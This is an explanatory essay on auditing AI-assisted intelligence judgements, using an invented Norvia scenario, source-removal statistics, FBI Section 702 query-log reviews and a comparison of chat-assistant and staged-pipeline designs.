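Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found similar disagreement among AI analysts on three datasets, even after another AI system had screened every run for faulty methods. They suggest giving the analysts a detailed specification to see how much disagreement remains. In the Norvia case, an agency could tell every run to consider ferries and to treat reports from the same contractor as one source. If the answers then converged, the vagueness of the original question probably caused much of the earlier disagreement.

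Agreement between runs measures the model's consistency, not the probability of the event. If 16 of 20 runs return "likely", that does not mean Norvia has an 80 per cent chance of building warships. A model that always misreads the cranes could wrongly return "likely" in all 20 runs.

### Removing a source

Repeated runs are essential to a source-removal test, because one changed answer could be chance. Suppose the auditor of the Norvia judgement runs the model 20 times with all eight reports and then 20 times without each of two of them. Report A contains the satellite images of the cranes, and report B comes from the contractor:

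| Reports given to the model | Runs that answer "likely" |
|---|---|
| All eight | 16 of 20 |
| All except A | 6 of 20 |
| All except B | 15 of 20 |

Without A, the share falls from 80 to 30 per cent. If A made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up only about four times in 1,000 such tests. A rough 95 per cent range for the true fall is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/20 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/20]

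where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares with and without the report. For A, this gives a fall of between 23 and 77 percentage points. The test doesn't measure A's influence precisely, but it gives good evidence that A matters.

The auditor can't tell from these runs whether B matters a good deal or not at all. The two sets differ by one answer of "likely", the smallest gap possible with a total of 31, and the 95 per cent range for the change runs from a fall of 31 percentage points to a rise of 21. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real fall from 80 to 75 per cent, the auditor would need about 1,100 runs with B and 1,100 without it.

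These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Twenty runs at a temperature of zero, on a server with exactly repeatable output, would produce the same answer 20 times and count as a single observation. The auditor also has to stop the retrieval software from replacing the removed report with the ninth-ranked one, because the test would then remove one report and add another at the same time.

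The test clearly shows how A affects the model's answers in general, but it can't show what produced one particular answer. The model still answers "likely" in 6 of 20 runs without the images, so the original answer might have been the same without them.

### Reports with a common origin

B may look unimportant because another report repeats its claim. Suppose report C is a trade newsletter article whose only source is the same contractor. The auditor removes C alone and still gets "likely" in 16 of 20 runs. When the auditor removes both B and C, the number drops to 7. Either report alone gave the model the contractor's claim about the welders, so removing only one left the claim in place.

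Curveball is an extreme case because almost 100 reports came from him. An auditor who removed them one at a time might have concluded that none mattered. The permanent source numbers described earlier would let software remove them all together, but a newsletter article has no such number unless someone finds out where its author got the story.

Without that information, the auditor could try every combination, but eight reports have 256 possible combinations, or 5,120 runs at 20 runs each. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, tests a random selection of combinations instead. For each one, it calculates the probability *p* that the model would give its original answer, then fits the results to a formula:

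log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it is absent, *b* is a constant, and each *w* estimates how much that source contributed. The method calculates the probability of the original wording directly, so it avoids the chance variation in a count of 20 runs. It requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

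Some of the random combinations leave out both B and C, so ContextCite can detect an influence that single removals miss. But its formula adds up separate contributions, which B and C do not make, so it may split the credit between them or give most of it to one. An auditor who knows they share an origin should still treat them as one source.

### What survived from a financial project

In October 2026, Yufeng He of the University of Hong Kong tried to work out what could be proved from the surviving records of a project in which language models proposed formulas for predicting share prices (*Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining*). One version of the system used three agents with different roles, and another used 20 specialists. The project's reports seemed to show that one design worked better than the other.

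The records couldn't support that comparison. The three-agent system's average score covered all 67 formulas it had kept, while the other system's average covered only the best formula from each of 20 rounds. Some of the model names came from a report template, not from the requests the software had sent, so they didn't show which models had run. Nobody had recorded whether both systems started with the same formulas.

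A saved catalogue was even more misleading. Before saving it, the program had discarded every formula without a positive score on data kept apart from the original selection. All 1,837 formulas in the catalogue therefore had positive scores, which looked like strong evidence that they worked. An earlier file still contained 368 formulas with negative scores.

The formulas themselves were still usable. He fixed the list at the 1,047 that the project had chosen by an earlier rule, then tested them all on public data for 40 Chinese shares. He could score 923, of which 671 had a positive average relationship with later price changes and 252 a negative one. When he found a fault in the code that had affected 57 formulas, he corrected it and ran the whole list again. The results for the other 990 stayed the same.

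Even so, the results did not show that the agents had any skill, because some simple measures, such as the number of shares traded, also correlated positively with later prices. This is one person's case study, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

A formula gives the same result whichever model proposed it, so He could test the formulas without the models but could not rerun the search that had produced them. An intelligence agency that lost access to a model would be in a similar position. It could still recalculate the odds from an analyst's recorded weights and compare each extracted passage with its source, but it couldn't find out how often the model would have extracted a different passage.

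Failures are missing from the catalogue, and repeated runs could be left out of a log in the same way. If an analyst runs the Norvia question 20 times and saves only the runs that answer "likely", an auditor will get a false picture even if every entry in the log is genuine. To prevent this, the software would have to save each run before anyone saw the answer.

### Giving the file to a second team

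Human analysts can't forget their first analysis of a file, but a manager can give the same file to people who haven't seen the first team's answer. The manager could also withhold one source from a second team and give it to a third. This resembles a source-removal test, but few agencies could spare enough analysts to separate the effect of the source from ordinary differences between teams.

Those differences can be large. Cui and Alexander cite an experiment in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Human analysts, like language models, can therefore give unstable answers, and an agency that repeated its human analyses might be surprised by how much they varied.

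A second team can test whether the file supports the judgement, but it can't show what persuaded the first team. Even if the second team also concludes that Norvia will probably build warships, the first team may have relied on last year's forecast. Running a replacement model on the old documents has the same limitation. If the original model is still available, an auditor can at least examine the system that produced the judgement.

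A second team can also notice that the file is inadequate and ask for more information. A replay is supposed to keep the inputs fixed, so it will reproduce the gaps in the file.

Repeating a human analysis without one of its sources requires analysts who don't already know what that source said, and they can be hard to find. To test whether the Steele dossier influenced the 2016 assessment of Russia, the CIA would need analysts who had never heard the dossier's claims, which have been public since January 2017.

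## Whether anyone would read the logs

Every test described so far needs someone to run it. A log may contain the ferry report, the manager's edit and all 20 repeated runs, but it only helps if someone reads it, notices a problem and acts on it. US officials have spent years trying to do this with another kind of intelligence log, the record of the FBI's searches of intercepted messages.

These reviewers check whether an FBI employee was legally entitled to run a search, not whether anyone drew sound conclusions from the results. The case therefore shows what people write down, and what others read, when the law requires a record, but it can't show how often a reviewer would notice a hidden assumption.

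### What the FBI has to record

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection, according to WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The agencies also collect messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of the material by entering a name, phone number or other term. If the term identifies an American, the search is legally a US person query and must follow stricter rules.

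The fullest public account comes from the watchdog inside the US Department of Justice (DOJ), in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). For each search for an American, the FBI must keep:

- the search term
- the date
- the identity of the person who ran it
- a written statement of the facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence.

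Since April 2024, a supervisor or lawyer has also had to approve the search beforehand, except in emergencies. Staff who search for a foreigner don't have to write down a reason.

The FBI took years to reach this point. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme largely in secret, found that the bureau's repeated improper searches broke the law and that its staff did not adequately record their reasons for searching. The FBI began asking for reasons in 2019 but let staff pick one from a drop-down list. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts.

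The FBI then made staff type an explanation before they opened the results, but some found ways to open the results without typing anything. Since September 2023, the software has required the explanation before it runs the search. Before that change, one employee labelled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner to avoid writing a justification.

An agency that asks analysts to log their linchpin assumptions could expect similar behaviour. If the form offers "source assumed reliable" as a menu option, many analysts will choose it, and an auditor will learn little from the entry.

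### What the reviewers found

Lawyers in DOJ's National Security Division read the logs, which the FBI sends them every week. If an entry is unclear, they email the person who ran the search. For the year from April 2024 they examined every search that the FBI had labelled as a search for an American, plus some of the others:

| Searches reviewed | Number | Broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All those labelled as searches for Americans | 9,089 | 127 (1.4%) |
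| Other searches, random sample from across the FBI | 498 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Other searches at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 (1.4%) |

People did read thousands of entries in these logs. Earlier reviews had uncovered much more serious violations, including searches for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The share of reviewed searches that failed the main legal test fell from 9.4 per cent in 2021 to less than 1 per cent in 2024–25. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing the problems, although the FBI made so many changes at once that nobody can say how much each one helped.

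Most of the recent errors were easy to recognise. Of the 127 faulty searches for Americans, 68 failed the legal test, and 37 of those were typing mistakes. In another 13, staff ran a broader search than a lawyer had approved. A reviewer can find both kinds of error by comparing the log with the approval form. Reviewers decided in only 18 cases that the facts did not justify the search. A weak judgement about Norvia's cranes is more like those 18 cases than like a typing mistake.

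The lawyers could read every entry partly because there were so few. The FBI reported almost 3 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021 and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. One investigation had inflated the earlier figure, and between the two periods the FBI stopped its software from including Section 702 material in searches by default. When there were more searches, reviewers saw only a fraction of them, and the court warned in 2023 that they might have missed serious violations.

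There were also fewer independent checks than overseers. The FBI's internal audit office examined the same searches for Americans, but the DOJ lawyers consulted its worksheet before they contacted anyone. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' verdicts instead of re-examining individual searches.

### What a sample can find

An agency that produces thousands of assessments a year would probably have to check a sample. Suppose 2 per cent of its assessments have a serious fault and a reviewer picks 100 at random. The chance that at least one of the 100 is faulty is

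1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

This is the chance of having a faulty assessment on the desk. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault. If the reviewer recognises a share *r* of the faults, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02*r*)¹⁰⁰

A reviewer who recognises half of them has a 63 per cent chance, and one who recognises a tenth has an 18 per cent chance. *r* is probably close to 1 for a typing mistake but likely to be much lower for an unstated assumption, since reviewers need to combine several people's ratings to apply the tradecraft standards reliably.

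Reviewing a sample of assessments is much better for showing that an agency has a problem than for catching a particular bad assessment. If the agency produces 5,000 assessments and reviews 100 at random, an assessment that misleads a minister has a 2 per cent chance of being reviewed.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses searches at random from the whole agency. The DOJ lawyers did this for the 498 searches, and the four violations they found suggest a true rate of between 0.2 and 2 per cent. For the larger group, they visited particular offices. Across both groups, they found 66 searches for Americans that staff had wrongly labelled as searches for foreigners. One person following outdated guidance had run 37 of them. If the lawyers had not visited that person's office, they would have found fewer than half as many.

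### Searches that left no record

The FBI's main search system had a filter that let staff choose a foreign target's phone number or email address, see a list of the people in contact with it, and open the messages of any of them. Some of those people were probably Americans. The FBI did not treat using the filter as a search, so the software did not require approval or a reason and kept no record of who used the filter or whom they selected.

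DOJ lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024. They can't use the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during visits, and they have found troublesome features this way before. They decided that using the filter did count as a search, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025, later restoring it with the usual prompts and records. Nobody could go back and check the earlier searches. The lawyers thought most of those searches would have passed the legal test, because the filter only narrowed the results of a search that someone had already run.

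Reviewers could not have found this gap by reading the log more carefully, because every entry in it might have been correct. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the gap makes the official totals and compliance rates for 2024 and 2025 incomplete. Suppose, using an invented figure, that staff had used the filter 3,000 times to select Americans without approval or a written reason. Searches that broke the rules would rise from 127 of 9,089 to 3,127 of 12,089, and the compliance rate would fall from 98.6 to about 74 per cent, mostly because of missing paperwork.

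An AI system could have the same gap. Suppose the Norvia analyst's screen has a button that hides reports about civilian shipping. If the developers treat the button as part of the display, they may log the search for "Veda shipyard" but not the click that hid the report on the ferry contract. The log would then show that the analyst had received the report, even though the analyst never saw it.

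The dispute over filters continued on 17 March 2026, when the surveillance court issued another ruling, which is still secret. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that the court ordered the government to rebuild filters that bypassed the required approvals and records. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for warrants, cites reports that the CIA and the National Security Agency use similar tools. Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which supports renewing the law, gives a more reassuring account. It cites a report by the staff of a federal privacy board that says the FBI now records and restricts uses of its filter as separate searches. The two accounts may describe different filters, but outsiders can't tell without the ruling.

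Eight days after the ruling, the government published *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that gives the FBI a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent. The small print limits this figure to searches that the FBI itself had identified as searches for Americans. Laperruque (2026) reports in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, later told a hearing that its searches were "over 99 percent compliant". His figure also leaves out searches that the FBI did not count.

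The law required the government to release the ruling or a summary of it by 13 September. The release was 72 days overdue when PPC Land reported that the privacy group EPIC had sued to obtain the ruling (*US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). Even when reviewers read the logs and a court acts on what they find, the people who rely on the compliance rate may not learn of the result.

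The FBI also keeps no record of some decisions to refuse a search. Its deputy director must personally approve searches for politicians and journalists. A former deputy director, Paul Abbate, told the inspector general that he had turned down several requests, but the bureau had kept only the ones he approved. The inspector general recommended recording all requests, perhaps in a spreadsheet. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. Similarly, if an intelligence agency logged only the drafts its managers approved, an auditor could not tell whether the managers had rejected every draft that mentioned ferries.

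### Reviewers who trust the draft

The first reviewer of a machine's output is usually the analyst who asked for it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link inside Google's AI summaries in about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had a summary. Most of those people had little reason to check the sources. An analyst with a duty to cite sources has more reason to check them, but the result suggests that a visible citation alone does not lead many people to open the source.

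People can also fail to correct a confident answer when the evidence against it is in front of them. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Models are better now, which may make this problem rarer but also harder to notice, because a reviewer who has just read 50 sound drafts has less reason to expect a fault in the next.

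Neither study tested intelligence reviewers or showed how a deadline changes their behaviour, but AI may well leave them less time for each draft. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may get results from a machine in seconds and then wait hours or days for colleagues to check the sources and approve the product. Suppose a manager has ten hours a week for review and the team writes 20 assessments, which allows 30 minutes for each. If AI helps the team write 60, the manager has ten minutes for each, which is enough to read the text and perhaps open two or three sources, but not to go through a log of 150 searches.

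Software can choose which entries a reviewer should read first, but reviewers may then stop reading the rest, however accurate the software is. The FBI's audit office has developed a Query Assistant that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. One witness told the inspector general that staff might rely too much on the rating. Someone who sees "high risk" may abandon a proper search instead of fixing the form. The tool was not yet in use, so the inspector general could not test whether this happens.

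### What people stop writing down

FBI staff call the consequences of running an improper search "FISA jail". Several witnesses told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" discouraged some colleagues from searching at all. Searches for Americans fell by more than 90 per cent in the year to November 2024, and some officials worried that the bureau was missing threats. A log can't show which searches staff avoided, because it records only the searches they ran.

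The evidence that fear caused the fall is weak. No employee the inspector general interviewed admitted being reluctant to search, and nobody has analysed the reasons for the fall. New approval forms also made searches slower, and the official count left out use of the filter. The number of searches rose again in 2025, to 7,413. Penalties have been rare. By November 2024, the FBI had judged more than 800 cases and found negligence in six.

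Analysts may have more to fear from a log than FBI agents do, because it could record their opinions. Suppose the Norvia analyst's minister has said publicly that new warships are coming. The analyst wants to ask a chat program, "If the minister is wrong, what would we expect to see at Veda?" A manager who later reads the question might take it for disloyalty, so the analyst asks a colleague over coffee instead. The log then contains no doubts, and an auditor may conclude that nobody had any. Even without such logs, officials voiced some of their most serious doubts about Curveball in conversation, and a log that people distrust would encourage more of this.

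Such distrust would have some basis. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported in 2025 that a team working for Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had sought emails and chat logs from the largest spy agencies and wanted to use AI to search them for signs that staff were undermining the administration's agenda. Analysts could become more careful about what they type even without knowing whether the team got the messages.

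Old records can also expose people to later political disputes. The CIA officers who argued by email about the 2016 assessment of Russia could not have known that their messages would become part of one nine years later. The emails were valuable to the reviewers because the officers had written frankly, and officers who expect their emails to be used this way may write less frankly.

But a record can protect the person who makes it. Since June 2023, one FBI field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search, including searches for foreigners. Its staff told the inspector general that they appreciated the "top cover", and that it helped to have reasons written at the time. Elsewhere, reviewers ask about searches for foreigners weeks or months later, when the people who ran them may no longer remember why. Similarly, an analyst who has logged a doubt about the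 cranes can prove it later if the forecast fails, which gives analysts a reason to be candid, at least if they trust whoever holds the log.

### Who holds the log

Supporters of logging can reply that an agency can reduce both problems, unread logs and guarded analysts, by deciding in advance who reads which logs and why. If the agency picks most of the assessments it reviews at random, a manager can't use the process to target one analyst, and every analyst knows that someone may read their work. The agency can also review all of its most consequential assessments, as the DOJ lawyers did with every search for a politician or journalist.

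It also matters who keeps the log. The DOJ lawyers don't work for the FBI, and they must report violations to the court. The FBI's internal audit office is in a weaker position. The office's national security unit had three full-time employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant, and in 2025 the bureau began to merge the office into another division and abolished its top job. The lawyers still depend on logs that the FBI produces. An outside body that received each entry as the software made it could stop an agency from deleting or rewriting entries, if its staff were cleared for the compartments that hold the most secret material. But it would have received no entries from the filter. To find a gap of that kind, reviewers also have to watch people work and ask which actions the software doesn't log.

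Independence from the analysts' own agency may not be enough. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in April 2026 would require the office of the Director of National Intelligence to review, each month, every FBI search for an American, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The Senate voted in June not to take it up. The director's office is outside the FBI, but it wanted to search staff messages for dissent, according to the Washington Post. Analysts would have good reason to prefer a custodian who doesn't answer to the same leaders.

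An agency could also forbid managers to use a log in decisions about promotion or discipline unless there is evidence of deliberate falsification. The FBI has taken a small step in this direction by creating a faster process for staff whose only offence was a few typing mistakes. Such a rule reassures people only while they expect it to last, and a new director can withdraw an internal policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

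These rules don't make reviewers better at recognising faults, but an agency can test its reviewers with planted faults, as it can test an automated checker. If they notice six of 20, *r* is about 0.3, and a sample of 100 has about a 45 per cent chance of exposing a problem that affects 2 per cent of assessments, compared with 87 per cent if reviewers noticed every fault.

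## Which design choices decide the outcome

An agency's software design choices largely determine what an auditor can later find. Two systems can use the same model and archive and still leave very different records of a judgement.

### One question, two designs

Suppose a minister asks whether Norvia will test a long-range missile within 30 days. The archive has four relevant reports:

- Satellite images show fuel trucks beside a launch pad.
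- Norvia has told ships to stay out of an area of sea from 10 to 14 June.
- An intercepted message recalls engineers from leave.
- A trade magazine says that Norvia's weather service will launch a satellite from the same pad on 12 June.

In one design, the analyst asks a chat assistant the question. The system retrieves eight documents. The model reads them together and drafts three paragraphs with citations, calling a test "likely". The magazine article ranks twenty-third, so the model never receives it. The analyst changes some wording and pastes the text into an assessment. The system saves only the visible conversation.

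The CIA's OSIRIS platform looks much like the invented assistant from a user's point of view. It summarises open sources with language models and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The poor record-keeping is part of the invented example, not a description of OSIRIS.

The other design is a staged pipeline, which splits the analysis into separate recorded steps:

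1. *Search.* The software saves each query and the full ranking. The analyst opens the magazine article, rejects it and types "civilian launch, not relevant".
2. *Extraction.* The model reads one document at a time and copies out relevant passages. The software confirms that each passage appears word for word in its document.
3. *Weighing.* The analyst enters assumptions, a weight for each piece of evidence and a probability before seeing any draft.
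4. *Drafting.* The model writes from the accepted passages and the analyst's entries, and attaches a passage number to every factual sentence.
5. *Checking.* A different model, and a colleague who did not work on the assessment, compare the draft with its sources.
6. *Editing.* The software saves every change with the editor's name and the time.

This assessment also calls a test "likely", because the analyst has made a mistake about the satellite. A year later, an auditor asks the four audit questions about both assessments:

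| Audit question | Chat assistant | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| What did the author consult and leave out? | The conversation shows the cited documents but not the magazine article | The log shows the searches, the ranking and the reason for rejecting the article, but nothing the analyst read elsewhere |
| Does each statement match its source? | The auditor has to find the relevant passage in each cited document | The passage is stored beside the sentence |
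| Which assumptions carry the judgement? | The auditor sees only those that the model or analyst happened to mention | The auditor sees those the analyst entered, and can look for others in the weights and rejected documents |
| What produced the judgement, and what would have changed it? | The auditor has the model's stated reasons and the final text | The auditor has the analyst's weights, the first probability and every edit, but not the thinking behind the weights |

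The pipeline did not prevent the mistake, but it lets the auditor find it in a few minutes.

### Ranking the choices

Nobody has tested all the differences between these designs against one another, so any ranking has to rest on argument. A choice matters more if it affects several audit questions, and if an auditor can't recover the missing information later. On that basis, the order for a system in which the analyst makes the judgement is:

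1. Record reasons and sources at the time.
2. Decide whether a person or a model makes the judgement.
3. Keep rejected material.
4. Confine statements to cited passages.
5. Use a checker who is independent of the drafter.
6. Keep the model version.
7. Make the records tamper-evident, so that later changes show.

If the model makes the judgement, the model version moves up to third place, because the auditor needs it to repeat the analysis or remove a source.

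### Recording at the time

Recording comes first because it affects all four questions. If nobody recorded the work and the analyst has to reconstruct it a year later, the auditor can still compare the report's sentences with their sources. But there will probably be no record of the searches, early doubts or first probability estimate, and the analyst may misremember them.

A saved conversation is the simplest record of work with a chat assistant. In *LLMography*, Bousmah (2026) proposed treating it as part of a document's sources, like a bibliography, and built a program to score how much it reveals. The program used an OpenAI model to rate conversations from 19 final-year engineering students, totaling 462 turns. The average score was 72.8 out of 100 for auditability and 77.1 for how traceable the final output was.

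Nobody compared the model's scores with a human reviewer's, and some of the model's scores look odd. The three conversations with only one turn received traceability scores of 0, 90 and 100. The one that scored 0 received the label "minimal AI assistance", although the program has another label for insufficient traceability.

Bousmah's descriptions of the conversations are more useful than the averages. Conversations that included command outputs, file checks and named documents generally scored higher than vague ones. According to several reports, the students had done little to validate their sources. Bousmah also notes that a transcript may omit deleted messages, offline edits and work in other programs. The chat assistant's record of the missile question has the same weakness, because the analyst made the last changes outside the conversation.

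If the analyst edits the model's draft inside the pipeline, the pipeline can record those changes. It also saves the analyst's probability estimate before the draft appears, so an auditor can see whether the draft changed the analyst's mind. For example, an analyst who entered 40 per cent and then approved "likely" has moved towards the model's wording, and the auditor can ask why.

### Who makes the judgement

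Whether an analyst or a model makes the judgement affects what an auditor can learn about its assumptions and causes. An auditor can question an analyst, but the analyst can't repeat the judgement without remembering the first one. A model's analysis can be run again from the start, though the auditor can't rely on the model's account of its reasons.

An analyst's recorded weights offer something that neither an interview nor repeated runs provide, which is a calculation that other people can correct. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance of a missile test, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst thinks the warning to ships is four times as likely if a test is coming, the fuel trucks three times and the recalled engineers twice. Multiplying the odds by all three weights gives

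1 × 4 × 3 × 2 to 9, or 24 to 9

which is a probability of about 73 per cent. An auditor can see that the calculation treats the three pieces of evidence as independent. That is an assumption, and the analyst may not have noticed making it.

An auditor learns more from the weights if the analyst chose them without help, so the order of steps matters. An analyst who enters weights before seeing the model's suggestions leaves a record of both.

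### What the analyst rejected

The rejected magazine article changes the calculation more than any of the accepted reports. If Norvia is about to launch a weather satellite from the same pad, it would need fuel and engineers there and would probably warn ships away, whether or not it also planned a missile test. Suppose the auditor decides that, given the satellite launch, the three signs together are only twice as likely if a test is coming as if one isn't. The odds of a test are then 2 to 9, and its probability falls from 73 to about 18 per cent.

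Without a record of the rejection, the auditor might still find the article by repeating the original search, provided the archive saves earlier versions and the ranking model still works. But the auditor would not know whether the analyst had read the article, or why it made no difference. This matters because an analyst who never saw the article needs a better search tool, while one who dismissed it as irrelevant needs help with a mistake in reasoning.

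A log should distinguish documents that appeared in a ranking from those that someone opened. Otherwise an auditor might blame the analyst for ignoring a report that only appeared in a long list. Asking analysts to explain why they didn't use each document would be tiresome, so an agency could ask only about the ones they opened and a few that the software identified as evidence against the judgement.

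### One document at a time

If a system must attach a passage to every factual sentence, an auditor can check the sentences quickly. The rule also makes it harder for the model to include claims from its training. The chat assistant might write that Norvia usually tests missiles in June, even if no document in the archive contains that claim. The pipeline would have to find a passage that supports the sentence or leave it out.

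*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez et al., 2026) describes a tool that makes such checks easier. QualAnalyzer works inside Google Sheets and is meant for researchers who study interviews, essays and similar texts. Each row contains one text. The software sends the text to a model with a standard set of instructions and writes the answer in the same row. It keeps the text, the instructions and the answer.

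In simplified notation, if *M* is the model and *D*₁ to *D*ₙ are the documents, the chat assistant produces one answer from everything together:

*Y* = *M*(*D*₁, *D*₂, …, *D*ₙ)

QualAnalyzer produces one answer for each document:

*y*ᵢ = *M*(*D*ᵢ)

An auditor who doubts *y*₃ has to read only *D*₃, but a mistake in *Y* might have come from any of the documents or from how the model combined them.

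In one of two case studies, researchers had GPT 5.2 search 23 interview transcripts for three topics, then repeated the task. For each transcript, the two runs found the same topics. Their counts of how often each topic came up matched exactly in 83 to 87 per cent of transcripts and never differed by more than one.

The model's counts matched the original human coding less closely. The human coding recorded 11, 33 and 28 mentions of the three topics. The model found 17–19, 43–44 and 40–41, although it had only 23 of the original study's 30 interviews. Lu and colleagues do not establish which coding was right, but the tool saved a quotation for each mention, so a reviewer could check whether the extra ones were valid. A summary of all the interviews would have given the reviewer much less evidence to check.

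The study shows that the tool keeps useful records, but it doesn't measure how much those records help an auditor. The researchers did not run the same task with all the transcripts in one prompt for comparison. They also gave the model each essay and transcript whole, so the results don't show what happens when the software splits a long document into passages. They rated auditability as high when a model processes each document separately, moderate for human researchers, and low when a model reads everything together. They based these ratings on argument and earlier research, not on auditors' performance.

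Processing each document separately also has a serious drawback for intelligence. The answer for one document would include the instruction for ships to stay away between 10 and 14 June, and the answer for another would include the satellite launch due on 12 June, but neither would connect the dates. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that QualAnalyzer cannot combine several texts into one judgement, and suggest using it alongside methods that analyse documents together.

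Someone still has to connect the dates, and earlier tests of research systems found most errors in the step that combined material. In this pipeline, the analyst does that step. An agency that prefers to use a model for it should keep its most detailed records of that step, including every passage the model received.

### Checkers, versions and altered records

An independent checker reduces the number of mistakes that reach readers. It ranks below the first four choices because, if no one checks the analysis at the time, an auditor with the stored passages can still do so later. A checker also needs the right documents. If a second model receives only the accepted passages on the missile question, it will find that every sentence matches its source. To catch the main mistake, it would have to search the archive itself or read the rejected article.

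The model version matters less in the pipeline because the model only copied passages and wrote up the analyst's judgement. An auditor can compare the passages and the draft with the saved material without rerunning the model.

A tamper-evident log can use hashes. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes an entry from "civilian launch, not relevant" to "article not found", the hashes for that entry and all later ones no longer match. The agency could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so an outside body should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. The hash would not let that body read the secret entries.

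This method can't reveal a click that the software never logged, and it affects the auditor's answers only if someone alters the record, so it ranks last for catching everyday mistakes. It would matter much more in a dispute over whether a director had rewritten the evidence after a missile test.

### What the choices cost

The table lists the choices in the same order. Except for those described earlier, the effects are estimates of what an agency could expect, and their size would depend on the agency's systems.

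| Choice | Time | Coverage | Storage | Security | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record at the time | High, if analysts write reasons | Misses phone calls and conversations | Low | Exposes doubts to anyone who gets the log | May improve care but reduce candour |
| Let the analyst judge | High | Allows fewer questions | Low | Little change | Loses accuracy where the model judges better |
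| Keep rejected material | Low, until analysts have to explain | Misses searches outside the system | Low to moderate | Puts many secrets in one file | Little direct change |
| Confine statements to passages | Moderate | Leaves gaps where the archive is thin | Low | Little change | Excludes useful background knowledge |
| Use an independent checker | Moderate to high | May reach only some assessments | Low | Gives more people access | Reduces errors if the checker is good |
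| Keep the model version | Low for analysts | Excludes models the supplier won't let the agency keep | High | Old software may have known flaws | No effect on the original answer |
| Make records tamper-evident | Low | Protects only logged actions | Low | Makes secrets entered by mistake harder to delete | None |

Time is a bigger obstacle than storage. If entering weights, assumptions and reasons added 40 minutes to each of 5,000 assessments a year, it would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time analysts. A large agency could spare that time, but an analyst with an hour to answer a minister might reasonably skip this step.

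By comparison, a ranked list of 200,000 reports takes up 2.4 megabytes at 12 bytes per entry. Even with 150 searches for each of the 5,000 assessments, the rankings would take up 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copies of web pages and images would take more space. A model with 671 billion weights needs about 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight, but the agency also has to maintain computers that can run it.

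Recording rules can also push work into channels that aren't recorded. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used Directive 203's probability scale, which he calls restrictive and cumbersome. He adds that the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call to the customer. If the pipeline covers only formal assessments, it might miss the most important answer a minister receives, and a demanding form could make that more likely.

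Classification can also limit who may audit an AI system's output. Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), if a system could reveal secret data it has been exposed to, its output must normally carry the highest classification of that data, though staff can apply different markings where existing guidance allows. A chat assistant with access to the most secret archives might therefore produce an answer about ships and fuel trucks that few auditors are allowed to read. Giving the model one document at a time might help, but each agency's chief AI officer has to decide whether a system could reveal what it has read.

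An agency can improve the chat assistant without building the whole pipeline. The software could automatically save the full ranking, the hidden instructions and the model version. It could also prompt the analyst for a probability and one main assumption before it shows the answer. Entering them might take two minutes. The auditor would then find the magazine article at number twenty-three in the ranking and could see whether the draft had changed the analyst's estimate. The record would still not show which passage supported each sentence.

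### What officials require and propose

Directive 505 leaves the decision with staff, who must be able to review and challenge AI recommendations, and to reject or replace them when appropriate. ODNI does not say whether staff should reach their own view first, or how much a model may contribute before the judgement stops being theirs.

The directive also requires agencies to track where their AI comes from and to list every model in a central registry. Agencies must normally give the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice before changing an AI system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. These rules would help an auditor identify the model that answered the missile question, but they don't require the agency to keep a working copy of it.

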